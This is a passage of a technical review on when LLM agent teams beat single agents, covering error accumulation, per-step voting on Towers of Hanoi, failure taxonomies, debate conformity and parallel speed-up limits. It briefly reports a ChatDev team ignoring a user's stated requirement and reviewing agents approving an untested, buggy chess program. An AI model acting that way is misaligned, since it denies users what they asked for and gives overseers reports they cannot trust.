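In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) interrupted models after every step and made them answer. The questions were mostly about images. The models had the right answer at some point but finished with a wrong one on 24% of free-form questions and 11% of multiple-choice questions. Asking for an answer after every step gives a model more chances to be right by luck, but luck should matter most on multiple-choice questions, where the rate was lower.

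The researchers also classified the errors in 4,842 of these chains. Most were logical errors or new misreadings of the image, and few were calculation errors. Misreading an image resembles problem drift because the model then answers a question about a different picture.

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) read 80 cases in which DeepSeek-R1-32B changed a right answer to a wrong one on competition mathematics. The usual cause was explicit second-guessing, in which the model reconsidered the correct answer and rejected it (54 cases). In another 16, it tried a different method and made a mistake. The other ten were artefacts of degraded output. The paper's larger counts of such changes are unreliable. It describes them as totals from each token limit up to the maximum, which cannot increase as the starting limit rises, yet the reported number of harmful changes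 increases from 31 to 83.

Recent models can also go wrong at the end of a solution. *EngTrace* (2025) checks solutions to engineering problems against the intermediate results in a reference solution. Most of Claude Sonnet 5's wrong solutions reached all of those results but missed the final answer.

### Where the single agent and the team went wrong

Tran and Kiela compared the reasoning of the single agent and the sequential team on MuSiQue's four-hop questions, with a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens. The table groups the questions by which system answered correctly and gives the percentage of cases in which the correct answer appeared anywhere in each system's reasoning.

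| Which system was right | Gemini 2.5 Flash: questions | Answer in reasoning: single / team | Qwen3-30B: questions | Answer in reasoning: single / team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the team | 72 | 12.5 / 41.7 | 60 | 18.3 / 56.7 |
| Only the single agent | 124 | 42.7 / 18.6 | 96 | 63.5 / 28.1 |
| Both | 265 | 61.9 / 64.5 | 209 | 73.7 / 78.5 |
| Neither | 714 | 3.4 / 2.7 | 810 | 3.3 / 3.6 |

Both systems were wrong on 61% of questions with Gemini and 69% with Qwen, so the cause of these failures is not specific to teams. Tran and Kiela describe them as "mutual drift". But the correct answer almost never appeared in either system's reasoning, which would also happen if the model didn't know a fact it needed.

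In Tran and Kiela's tests with Gemini, a wide search didn't distinguish the team's failures from its successes. When only the single agent was right, the team's reasoning mentioned 10.3 people, places or other entities on average, compared with 5.9 for the single agent, though the team also wrote about twice as much. Tran and Kiela conclude that the team explored too widely in these cases and drifted. When only the team was right, it again mentioned about twice as many entities (9.5 against 4.8), and they credit the wider search for its success. With Qwen, the two systems wrote similar amounts and the difference in entities mentioned was small.

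Sometimes the correct answer appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. With Gemini, this happened to the team in 23 of the 124 cases that only the single agent got right (19%), and to the single agent in 9 of the 72 cases that only the team got right (12.5%). The rates are closer than the counts because the groups differ in size.

The percentages in the last row imply that, on questions neither system got right, the single agent dropped about 24 more answers and the team about 19 more. This brings the totals to about 33 for the single agent (4% of its wrong answers) and 42 for the team (5%). The team got 52 fewer questions right overall, so its nine extra dropped answers can explain only a small part of the deficit. With Qwen, the same calculation gives 38 dropped answers for the single agent and 56 for the team, and the difference of 18 is half of the team's 36-question deficit.

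These counts are rough because a name can appear in the reasoning without being a candidate answer, and a search for exact wording misses answers phrased differently. Even when both systems were right, Gemini's reasoning contained the expected wording less than two-thirds of the time.

### Does staying close to the question's wording help?

Tran and Kiela also found that, on questions that only the single agent answered correctly, its reasoning shared many more words with the question than the team's did. They call this closeness "decisive", but it may instead be a result of finding the answer. A model that has worked out how the people and places in a question are connected will naturally mention them. The team's workers also respond to the planner's instructions, so their wording may follow the plan even when their reasoning is sound.

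Becker and colleagues tested whether changes in how closely agents' messages matched the task in meaning were related to changes in accuracy on MMLU-Pro. They measured similarity with a small language model and found a correlation of 0.024, which is close to none. Agents could answer correctly or incorrectly whether or not they stayed on topic.

Word overlap is an even cruder measure. In the clinic problem, "190 patients seen" shares its main words with the question but leaves out the condition that matters. The agents that changed "easier" to "harder" kept nearly every other word, so word overlap would be high even though they had reversed the meaning.

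Researchers would have to vary closeness to the question directly to test whether it improves accuracy. They could run the same team under two conditions with the same token limit. In one, the team would restate the question before every step, and in the other it would copy out an irrelevant passage of equal length. Listing the question's requirements before solving is a more targeted version of restating it, because the list repeats the conditions an answer must meet and not just the question's words.

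## Errors that build up over many steps and pass unchecked between agents

Over a long chain of reasoning, a small chance of error at each step becomes a large chance of a wrong answer, for a single model as well as a team. A team can also introduce errors when one agent hands work to another, but it can include checks that catch errors before they spread.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong. The chance of a correct answer is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. Now suppose a team takes the same 20 steps with four handoffs, and each handoff has a 97% chance of passing on everything the next agent needs. The chance of a correct answer falls to

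0.99²⁰ × 0.97⁴ ≈ 72%

A check that repairs 80% of faulty handoffs raises the reliability of each handoff to 99.4% and the chance of a correct answer to about 80%. If the check also introduces errors into 1% of the good messages, that chance falls to 77%.

Even with perfect handoffs, this team could only match the single agent's 82%. To do better, it must make fewer mistakes within the steps, which might happen if each agent works from a shorter context. With no repairs, the team would have to cut its error rate per step from 1% to about 0.4% to match the single agent.

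The same reasoning gives the longest task a model can do at a chosen success rate. If *p* is the accuracy of each step and *s* is the success rate, the number of steps is

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to show why small gains in accuracy matter. A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% increases that to 693 steps.

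The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that the model never recovers from one. Real systems can do better than it predicts, because a model may correct its mistakes or its errors may cluster in a few hard questions. For example, a model that makes no mistakes on nine questions out of ten and gets 10% of steps wrong on the tenth has an average accuracy of 99% per step. It answers 91% of 20-step questions correctly, while the formula predicts 82%.

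Real systems can also do worse. Accuracy may fall as the context grows, so accuracy measured on short tasks will be too high an estimate for long ones. A checking agent may miss a fault because it shares the misunderstanding that caused it. If the check in the example repairs only 20% of faulty handoffs, the team's chance of a correct answer is 74%.

### How far a single model gets

Sinha and colleagues measured how long models can carry out a plan they are given. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The model therefore didn't need outside knowledge or a plan of its own.

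In the simplest version, models received one word per turn and answered without writing out any reasoning. Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test, was almost always right on the first turn, but by turn 15, fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, the share of runs without mistakes would not have fallen below half until turn 69.

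To find out why, the researchers rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation. When they made all of them correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which suggests that the length of the context contributes to the decline. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell further. A model with mistakes in its own history becomes more likely to make new ones, an effect they call "self-conditioning". Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled 100 turns of correct history almost perfectly, but still got worse when the history contained errors.

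Reasoning models did not have this problem. With thinking turned on, Qwen3's accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Its written reasoning didn't refer to those answers, which may be why they did no harm. For models that didn't reason, deleting old turns helped, while prompting them to check their own answers was only a partial fix.

A fresh agent in a team could benefit in the same way, because it doesn't have the previous agent's mistakes in its context. But if the total it receives is wrong, it will carry that error forward. The tests of self-conditioning don't measure this error, because they count a correct addition to a wrong total as correct.

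Sinha and colleagues also tested how many words a model could be given in a single turn and still look up and add their numbers correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage more than six. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may get much further. Looking up and adding numbers is also easier than most steps in a real problem.

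If GPT-5's errors were independent, its score would imply about one mistake in every 10,000 steps, or about 100 in a task of a million steps.

### Voting at every step

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks by giving each agent only one step. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier tests, single models had succeeded reliably only up to five or six disks.

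The system, called MAKER, works as follows:

1. An agent receives the rules, a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
2. It returns the next move and the position that results.
3. The software discards the answer if it is too long or has the wrong format.
4. Other agents answer the same step until one answer has three more votes than any other.
5. The winning position goes to the agents responsible for the next step.

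All the agents used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't write a long chain of thought before answering. They made every move correctly.

The arithmetic shows why voting is so powerful here. Suppose an agent is right with probability *p*, and all wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. If an answer needs a lead of *k* votes, the correct one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ)

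If *p* is 99.9% and *k* is 3, the vote fails about once in a billion steps, so the chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error is 99.9%. If *p* is 99% and *k* is still 3, that chance falls to 34%, but requiring a lead of four votes instead of three raises it to 99%.

Voting has to happen at every step. Over a million steps, almost every complete attempt would contain a mistake, so there would be no correct attempt to choose by voting at the end. In the much shorter addition task, Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting on final answers only slightly increased the number of steps a model could complete correctly.

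Voting also takes more computation when each agent handles more steps, because correct answers must match over the whole sequence. Meyerson and colleagues derive a formula for this increase. At 99% accuracy per step and a target of 95% for the whole task, giving each agent 100 steps instead of one roughly doubles the computation, and giving each agent 1,000 steps multiplies it by about 17,000.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Every agent had the strategy, so none had to work out how to solve the puzzle. The next agent needs only the position of the disks and the previous move, so it is easy to write a short, complete handoff. Each step has one correct answer under the strategy, and a program can check whether two answers match. The model was wrong only about once in 1,000 steps when its answers were short, and its error rate barely changed as the researchers added disks.

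Most of the errors were also independent. When the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. A few steps in the full puzzle were harder for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds. Discarding long and badly formatted answers helped with such steps by reducing how often the first two votes were both wrong. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time.

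The clinic problem lacks some of these features. If the planner leaves out "of the patients who cancelled", all the agents that vote on the second step will receive the same faulty instruction. They could all agree on 190, because voting can correct mistakes in carrying out an instruction but not mistakes in the instruction itself.

MAKER is also closer to self-consistency applied at every move than to a team of specialists, since its agents share a model and instructions. A short computer program could solve the puzzle without a language model. Meyerson and colleagues chose it to test whether models can carry out a known strategy, and left finding a strategy mostly to later work. They tried a version in which agents also propose and vote on ways to divide a problem, and describe its early results on multiplying large numbers as promising.

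### What goes wrong in existing teams

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) catalogues failures in traces from existing multi-agent frameworks. Six experts read 150 traces averaging more than 15,000 lines each. The resulting Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) has 14 failure modes in three groups: problems with the system's design, misalignment between agents, and weak verification. The researchers then applied it to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, including MetaGPT and AG2 (formerly AutoGen).

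Three people labelled 15 traces, refining the definitions as they went. In the final rounds, their agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection, and its agreement with the human experts was 0.77. It missed about 23% of the failures the experts had marked, and about 17% of the failures it reported were not on the experts' list.

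Four of the modes concern the question itself or the check on the answer:

| Failure mode | What happens | Share of failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the task specification | The system breaks a stated requirement | 11.8 |
| Task derailment | Agents move away from the goal | 7.4 |
| No or incomplete verification | Agents leave out some or all of the checking | 8.2 |
| Incorrect verification | Agents check the work but not adequately | 9.1 |

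Together they make up 36.5% of the total. The 14 percentages in the paper add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of all the failures found, not of the traces. The most common failure mode was repeating a completed step, at 15.7%.

A user asked ChatDev, a framework whose agents play the staff of a software company, for a word game that chose a new word each day without a fixed list. ChatDev wrote a game with a fixed list anyway. In another case, a chess program that ran but had bugs passed review because the reviewing agents never tested it against the rules of chess.

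Withholding information from another agent accounts for only 0.85% of the failures, but this figure may undercount the information lost at handoffs. Cemri and colleagues note that different causes can produce the same visible behaviour, so a condition lost at a handoff may look like a broken requirement by the end.

They also redesigned two of the systems. The original ChatDev succeeded on 25.0% of 32 programming tasks. Clearer roles, including a rule that only senior agents could end a discussion, raised this to 34.4%, or three more working programs. A new workflow, which repeated the review until the agent playing the chief technology officer approved, raised it to 40.6%, or five more than the original. On the easier HumanEval tasks, the score rose from 89.6% to 90.3% with the clearer roles and 91.5% with the new workflow.

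The other redesign used AG2 to solve 200 grade-school math problems. With GPT-4, a better prompt that told the agents to verify their solution raised accuracy from 84.8% to 89.8%. A new team with a separate problem solver, coder and verifier reached 85.5%, a gain that wasn't statistically significant. With GPT-4o, each change raised accuracy by almost five points. A single agent could also follow an instruction to verify its work, so not all of these gains depend on having a team.

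Cemri and colleagues argue that many of the failures come from how developers organise teams, and that better models alone won't fix them. In their data, however, the model also matters a great deal. In 100 ChatDev runs with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, derailment occurred in 9 and broken requirements in 35. With the much smaller CodeLlama-7B, each occurred in 76.

The study catalogues team failures but has no single-agent runs of the same tasks, so it can't show whether a single agent would have succeeded. A model working alone can also ignore a requirement, repeat a step or approve a wrong answer. Many of the failure modes also appear in successful runs. According to the labels, MetaGPT broke a requirement in a third of its successful runs and a sixth of its failed ones, although these figures come from very few runs.

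A developer also can't use the catalogue to predict which failures are most likely given a system's design, as *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out.

Some failures come directly from the framework. AgentVerse, for example, begins by asking a model to list the agents to use, in an exact format, which a single agent would not need to do. *MASLab* (2025) tested AgentVerse with Qwen-2.5-14B and found that format errors caused 57% of its failures on the MATH benchmark.

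### How much teams amplify errors

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, an architecture and a benchmark. They report that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, while an orchestrator that reviews the agents' work limits this to 4.4. The 17.2 figure does not mean that independent agents give 17 times as many wrong answers as a single agent.

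Kim and colleagues measure amplification in two ways. The larger figures are "trace-level" estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on an analysis of the tokens in the traces. The "task-level" measure is the team's error rate divided by the single agent's, which they put at only about 1.1 to 1.3. The last column of this table shows the same ratio, calculated from the average success rates in the paper.

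| Architecture | Trace-level amplification | Average success (%) | Error rate relative to single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6 | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0 | 1.18 |
| Peer debate | 7.8 | 47.7 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2 | 1.03 |
| Orchestrator | 4.4 | 46.3 | 1.01 |

By these averages, only the independent agents make noticeably more errors than the single agent. That fits their design, since the software joins their outputs without comparing them. The trace-level figure, a measure of coordination failure, is harder to interpret. Independent agents score highest on it, even though they exchange no messages and have a coordination failure rate of 0% in the paper's own classification of errors.

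Trace-level amplification also did little to explain success in the paper's regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. It had no significant effect on its own (*p* = 0.658) or in combination with the number of tools (*p* = 0.332). It interacted significantly with the single agent's score (*p* = 0.022), which suggests amplification may do more harm on tasks a single agent already does well. However, that result was not among the three that remained significant after a correction for testing many factors at once.

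The regression is a weak test. The researchers used the same amplification value for an architecture on every benchmark, so it is hard to separate the effect of amplification from the effects of the architecture's other features.

The evidence is stronger for the more modest claim that review catches some errors. Agents failed to use previously established information in 24.1% of cases when they worked independently and in 8.3% with an orchestrator. Compared with the single agent, the rate of factual errors was 22.7% lower on average across the three architectures whose agents communicate, and 4.6% higher with independent agents. Average success hardly differed between the single agent and the communicating teams, so catching these errors doesn't seem to have led to many more completed tasks.

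### When agents make the same mistake

A vote or a review works best when agents make different mistakes. Suppose three agents are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. If they all fail on the same questions, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and adding agents won't help.

Agents that run on the same model have the same training, so they are likely to misread some questions in the same way. The million-step result is consistent with this, because the errors in the Towers of Hanoi were mostly random slips, which rarely happen twice at the same step. A misreading is more likely to recur each time the model receives the question.

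Even if agents' errors start out independent, discussion can make them less so. Suppose one agent in the clinic problem correctly answers 10 and two answer 190. If the first agent gives in to the others' arguments, all three answer 190. A majority vote picks 190 either way, but a judge who reads the answers after the discussion can no longer find the correct one.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied this process in debates on 7,300 tasks, including questions on medicine, finance and ethics. They used open-weight models of 3 billion to 120 billion parameters. The teams got 3,543 tasks wrong, and 3,211 of those debates lasted more than one round. A language model labelled the errors in these debates and in 500 successful ones. The table gives the percentage of debates with each kind of error, adjusted for differences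 in the mix of tasks.

| Kind of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35 | 35 |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39 | 38 |
| Reaching a consensus or decision | 51 | 93 |
| Recovering from a mistake | 37 | 94 |
| Agreeing too early | 20 | 71 |
| Keeping a wrong framing of the question | 8 | 60 |

Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, and 91.2% of the successful debates contained at least one. The researchers conclude that success depends less on avoiding mistakes than on recovering from them. The groups differed most, in relative terms, in keeping a wrong framing, which is the error most like counting the wrong patients in the clinic problem.

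Part of the contrast between failed and successful debates comes from how the labels are defined, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer has, almost by definition, failed to recover from a mistake. The labelling model also wasn't given the outcome of the successful debates, whereas the labels for failed ones came from summaries of how they had failed. This could have led to more faults being found in failed debates generally, but that would probably have raised their count of reasoning errors too, and that count was no higher.

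The timing of the errors is consistent with conformity. In the first round, agents mostly made individual mistakes in reasoning or in framing the question. In the second, when they first saw one another's answers, reasoning errors became less common and consensus errors more common. After an early agreement, agents were 1.6 times as likely as in comparable debates to ignore a later correction, and 2.8 times as likely to ignore a tool's result.

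Teams built on one model had more trouble recovering than mixed teams, but fewer problems communicating. Pitre and colleagues suggest that agents with the same model coordinate easily but share blind spots. This comparison covers only the kinds of error in failed debates, so it doesn't show that mixed teams fail less often.

Increasing the team from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures. Reasoning errors became less common, but teams more often suppressed a correct answer held by a minority. Giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect. Letting agents retrieve documents made a much larger difference, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of multi-hop questions. Retrieved documents can contradict a belief that all the agents share, while another copy of the same model may be unable to.

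## Which tasks can be divided among agents, and how to choose

Teams do best on tasks whose parts agents can work on at the same time, such as researching several aspects of a company. They do worst when each step needs the result of the one before. A developer can often tell which kind of task they have by reading its description, but formulas for choosing how to organize the agents have had only limited success.

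### Sequential dependence, difficulty and length

A task has sequential dependence when later steps need the results of earlier ones. A diagram can show how much, with a dot for each step and an arrow from each step to every step that uses its result. The task can't be finished faster than its longest chain of steps, however many agents work on it. With enough agents, a task of 100 one-minute steps takes five minutes if its longest chain has five steps, but 100 minutes if all the steps form one chain.

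A long task can consist of steps that barely depend on each other. Checking 1,000 invoices takes a lot of work, but each invoice can be checked independently. The question about the birthplace of the novelist who wrote *Things Fall Apart* takes only three short steps, but each step after the first needs the previous step's result.

Difficulty is a separate property. Each step of that question is easy, whereas a hard proof may depend on a single idea that can't be divided. A developer therefore can't decide whether to use a team just by knowing that a task is hard. On AIME's competition mathematics problems, Gao and colleagues found that a team consistently beat a single agent, although it generated 11 times as much text, while Fu and colleagues found that a single agent did better.

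Whether steps depend on each other also varies with the method. Someone who adds up 1,000 numbers one at a time needs each subtotal before the next, but ten people can each add 100 numbers and then combine the ten subtotals. A planner can create steps that a task doesn't need. The clinic problem takes only one calculation, a third of 30, so it had no separate steps to divide among agents.

### Large gains in finance, large losses in planning

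Kim and colleagues' comparison of a single agent with four kinds of team is also the broadest test of which tasks suit a team. It covers 260 configurations across six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-5 nano to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two benchmarks were tested with only eight models because Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The table shows the average percentage of tasks that three of the arrangements completed.

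| Benchmark | Type of task | Single agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Work of a junior financial analyst | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Workbench | Common office tasks, with 16 tools | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across web pages | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 52 | 44 | 51 |
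| PlanCraft | Making items in the game Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |

On Finance-Agent, the orchestrator raised success from the single agent's 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. On PlanCraft, the single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, while the teams succeeded between 17.0% and 34.6% of the time. Differences on the other benchmarks were smaller. Peer debate did slightly better than the single agent on Workbench and BrowseComp-Plus, with success rates of 66.4% and 34.7%, and no team beat the single agent on SWE-bench Verified. The results for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench are less certain because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

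On Finance-Agent, the orchestrator gained 28 points, and independent agents that sent one another no messages gained about 20. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require communication. It could have come from covering more material in parallel or from doing more work.

To explain the contrast, Kim and colleagues compared records of agents at work. In one PlanCraft task, the goal is to make a diorite wall. The single agent needs three turns:

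1. It looks up the recipe, which calls for six blocks of diorite in a two-by-three pattern.
2. It moves the diorite onto the crafting grid.
3. It crafts the wall.

The orchestrator splits the same task among three agents. One researches the recipe, another checks the inventory, and the third crafts the wall. Only the third agent's job is necessary, because looking up a recipe is instantaneous and every agent can already see the inventory. The single agent also looked up the recipe, but didn't have to assign that step to anyone or wait for a report. Kim and colleagues argue that teams used up their limited budget on this kind of coordination.

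In Finance-Agent, the single agent searched for news about a merger, then for company filings, and then followed up several leads one after another, but its research was not broad enough. In the multi-agent system, an orchestrator assigned news and regulation to one agent, filings to another and the effect on operations to a third. None of the three had to wait for the others, and the orchestrator then combined their findings.

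These examples make the explanation plausible, but the study has no separate measure of how easily a task can be divided. It gives each benchmark a complexity score from 0 to 1, meant to capture both sequential dependence and difficulty. PlanCraft, where teams did worst, scores 0.419, and Finance-Agent, where they did best, scores 0.407, so the score hardly distinguishes them. Kim and colleagues conclude that dependence matters more than complexity, but they base this on the results and the records of agents at work.

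### Predicting which arrangement will do best

Averaged over all benchmarks and team designs, using a team lowered success by 0.3% relative to the single agent. The paper gives a 95% interval from −58.7% to +77.2%, which mostly reflects how much the results varied from case to case rather than uncertainty about the average. Because the results varied so much, the average is useless for deciding whether to use a team on a particular task.

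Kim and colleagues propose that adding agents is unlikely to help if a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This rule correctly predicted the effect of a team for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94%) on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench, always choosing the single agent would also have matched the average results.

The 45% figure comes from a regression that expresses every factor in standard deviations. For a task with average single-agent success, adding agents has an estimated effect of +0.040. The effect falls by 0.236 for each standard deviation by which single-agent success exceeds the average, so it reaches zero at

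0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17

standard deviations above the average, which Kim and colleagues convert to about 45%. The 0.040 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be quite far from 45%.

The evidence for any threshold is also weaker than the paper suggests. The estimate of 0.236 was not statistically significant after a correction for testing many factors, and Kim and colleagues treat it only as a "directional pattern" once they allow for similarities between results from the same benchmark. The estimate that passed both checks shows that systems score higher on tasks where a single agent scores higher, which is unsurprising and doesn't show that teams stop helping. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), more cautiously presents the threshold as a practical rule for choosing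 a system, not as a universal principle.

The threshold and sequential dependence also lead to the same prediction for the two most striking benchmarks. A single agent scores above 45% on PlanCraft, which is sequential, and below 45% on Finance-Agent, which is divisible. Researchers need divisible tasks that a single agent already does fairly well to separate the two explanations. The share-price problems that Jwalapuram and colleagues designed are one example. GPT-5's baseline score was 57.0%, yet a hand-designed team, helped by ordinary code, scored far higher.

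For configurations left out of the fitting, the full regression picked the best of the five arrangements 87% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and 54% for a predictor based only on the language model's capability. But these configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the ones used for fitting. When Kim and colleagues left out an entire benchmark, which is closer to what a developer with a new kind of task faces, the regression had trouble predicting success rates on it.

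The regression's cross-validated fit was also modest, with an *R*² of 0.373, so it accounted for about 37% of the variation in held-out scores. A much simpler version that used only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so all the measurements of messages, overlap and efficiency added very little. In Kim and colleagues' January 2026 account, which covered 180 configurations and four benchmarks, *R*² was 0.513.

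### What the comparison held equal

Kim and colleagues state that they gave single agents and teams the same maximum number of iterations and matched their total reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial. Yet they also report that teams had large overheads. The first two columns of figures below come from the paper, and the last is calculated from its success rates and success per 1,000 tokens.

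| Arrangement | Turns per task | Reported overhead (%) | Implied tokens per task (single agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 11.4 | 58 | 1.3 |
| Peer debate | 26.1 | 263 | 2.9 |
| Orchestrator | 27.7 | 285 | 3.1 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515 | 4.8 |

The overheads match the increases in turns. For example, the orchestrator's overhead is (27.7 − 7.2) / 7.2, or 285%. The paper also describes the overheads as increases in token budgets, but turns vary in length, so the number of turns doesn't determine how many tokens a team used.

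The efficiency figures are harder to reconcile with an equal token budget. The single agent and the orchestrator had almost the same average success rate (46.6% and 46.3%), so if they had used the same number of tokens, their success per 1,000 tokens would also have been about the same. Instead, the paper reports 67.7 for the single agent and 21.5 for the orchestrator. The researchers may have matched only the reasoning tokens, while the efficiency figures also count messages and text that agents reread. Or both sides may have had the same limit, but the single agent stopped well before reaching it, as often happened in Tran and Kiela's tests.

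If the teams did use more computation, their losses on PlanCraft are even more striking, and it is less clear that they failed there because they ran short of budget. Their gains on Finance-Agent are also harder to interpret, since a single agent might have improved too if it had made several attempts.

Kim and colleagues infer from the growth in turns that each agent has too little room to reason once a team exceeds three or four members. Their test of team size doesn't fully support a firm limit. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while peer debate with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

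### How much agents have to tell one another

The diorite wall shows that a division of work can be pointless. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, worked out mathematically what different divisions would cost even if every agent did its part perfectly. They split an input of length *N* equally among *w* agents and count three things. Size is the total computation, depth is the longest chain of steps and so roughly the time taken, and communication is the number of messages. Their results leave out constant factors:

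| Task | Size | Depth | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | *w* | Constant | Constant |
| State tracking | *N* | *N*/*w* + log *w* | *w* |
| Reasoning over *k* hops | Up to *wk* | *k* | *k* |

Recall means finding one item, such as a customer's phone number in a long list. Every agent gets the customer's name and part of the list. Only the agent that finds the name has to report the number, so one message is enough. The team doesn't save time in this model, because a single agent can also find the item in a constant number of steps. But with a team, no agent needs the whole list in its context.

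State tracking means following something through a series of changes, such as the positions of pieces in a chess game. The paper's simplest example asks whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. For 11100100, four agents can each take two digits. The number of ones is even in 11, odd in 10, odd in 01 and even in 00. Combining neighbouring results gives an odd number for each half of the string. Two odd numbers add up to an even one, so the whole string has an even number of ones.

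This works because the grouping doesn't affect the result, so the agents can combine the two halves without going back to the digits. With 1,000 digits and 10 agents, each agent handles 100 digits, and combining the results takes about four more rounds. A team can do state tracking much faster if it sends more messages, even though the task looks sequential.

Adding agents doesn't shorten a chain of reasoning over several hops, because each hop needs a new question that depends on the previous answer. Suppose the agents must find the friend of *b*'s boss, and each agent holds one fact. The coordinating agent has to ask who *b*'s boss is and learn that it is *a* before it can ask who *a*'s friend is. Another agent then answers *c*. Adding agents also increases the total computation, because more agents have to process every question.

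In this model, a team can't reduce total computation by more than a constant factor, because a single agent can simulate the team. A team can save a lot of time only if the number of messages grows with the input. If that number stays constant, a single agent can already solve the task in a constant number of steps.

The results concern idealised agents that never make mistakes, so a developer can't use them to predict which arrangement will be more accurate. But they suggest why multi-hop questions are a poor choice for a team when all the information fits in one context. The team has to send messages at every hop and still can't finish sooner than a single agent.

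### How much time a team can save

Engineers have long faced the same problem when dividing work among computers. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies the engineers' theory to language models. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, and the figures below come from the March preprint.

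Their main tool is Amdahl's Law, which gives the speed-up from using several processors. If a share *p* of the work can run in parallel and there are *s* agents, the speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If a programming task has 20 one-minute subtasks, ten in a chain and ten independent, one agent needs 20 minutes. Five agents need 12 minutes, ten for the chain and two for the independent subtasks, which they share. Here *p* is 0.5, so the formula gives a speed-up of 1 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 1.67. Even with unlimited agents, the speed-up can't exceed 2.

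The formula assumes that nobody works on the independent subtasks while the chain is under way. If that work can overlap, two agents can finish in ten minutes, with one doing the chain and the other doing everything else. In that case, the formula underestimates what a small team can do. The task still can't take less time than its longest chain, so adding a third agent wouldn't help here.

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested the theory with one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. The agents wrote a mathematics library, analysed data or produced a drawing in code. Each task had 20 subtasks, of which 18 were independent in the most parallel version and 16 depended on one another in the most serial version. The experimenters assigned the subtasks to agents in advance.

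As predicted, teams gained the most speed on parallel tasks and almost none on serial ones, where they finished 1.13 times as fast as a single agent on average but used 5.83 times as many tokens. Even on parallel tasks, speed-ups were lower than the formula allows, mainly because of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

The median speed-up was 1.36 when the experimenters assigned the subtasks, but 0.88 when agents had to divide the work themselves, which means that a typical team that divided its own work took longer than one agent. Agents overwrote one another's files and started subtasks before the code they needed was ready. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. However, faster agents could take over jobs from slower ones, which cut the typical wait for the slowest agent from 2.64 seconds to 1.42.

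The better result depended on people who knew the structure of the task and divided it correctly. A model acting as orchestrator would have to work out that structure itself, and it could make mistakes like the one in the diorite example. Even if a team finishes sooner, its answer may be worse.

Other experiments with programming teams suggest that agents coordinate poorly. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work.

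### The strongest evidence for teams

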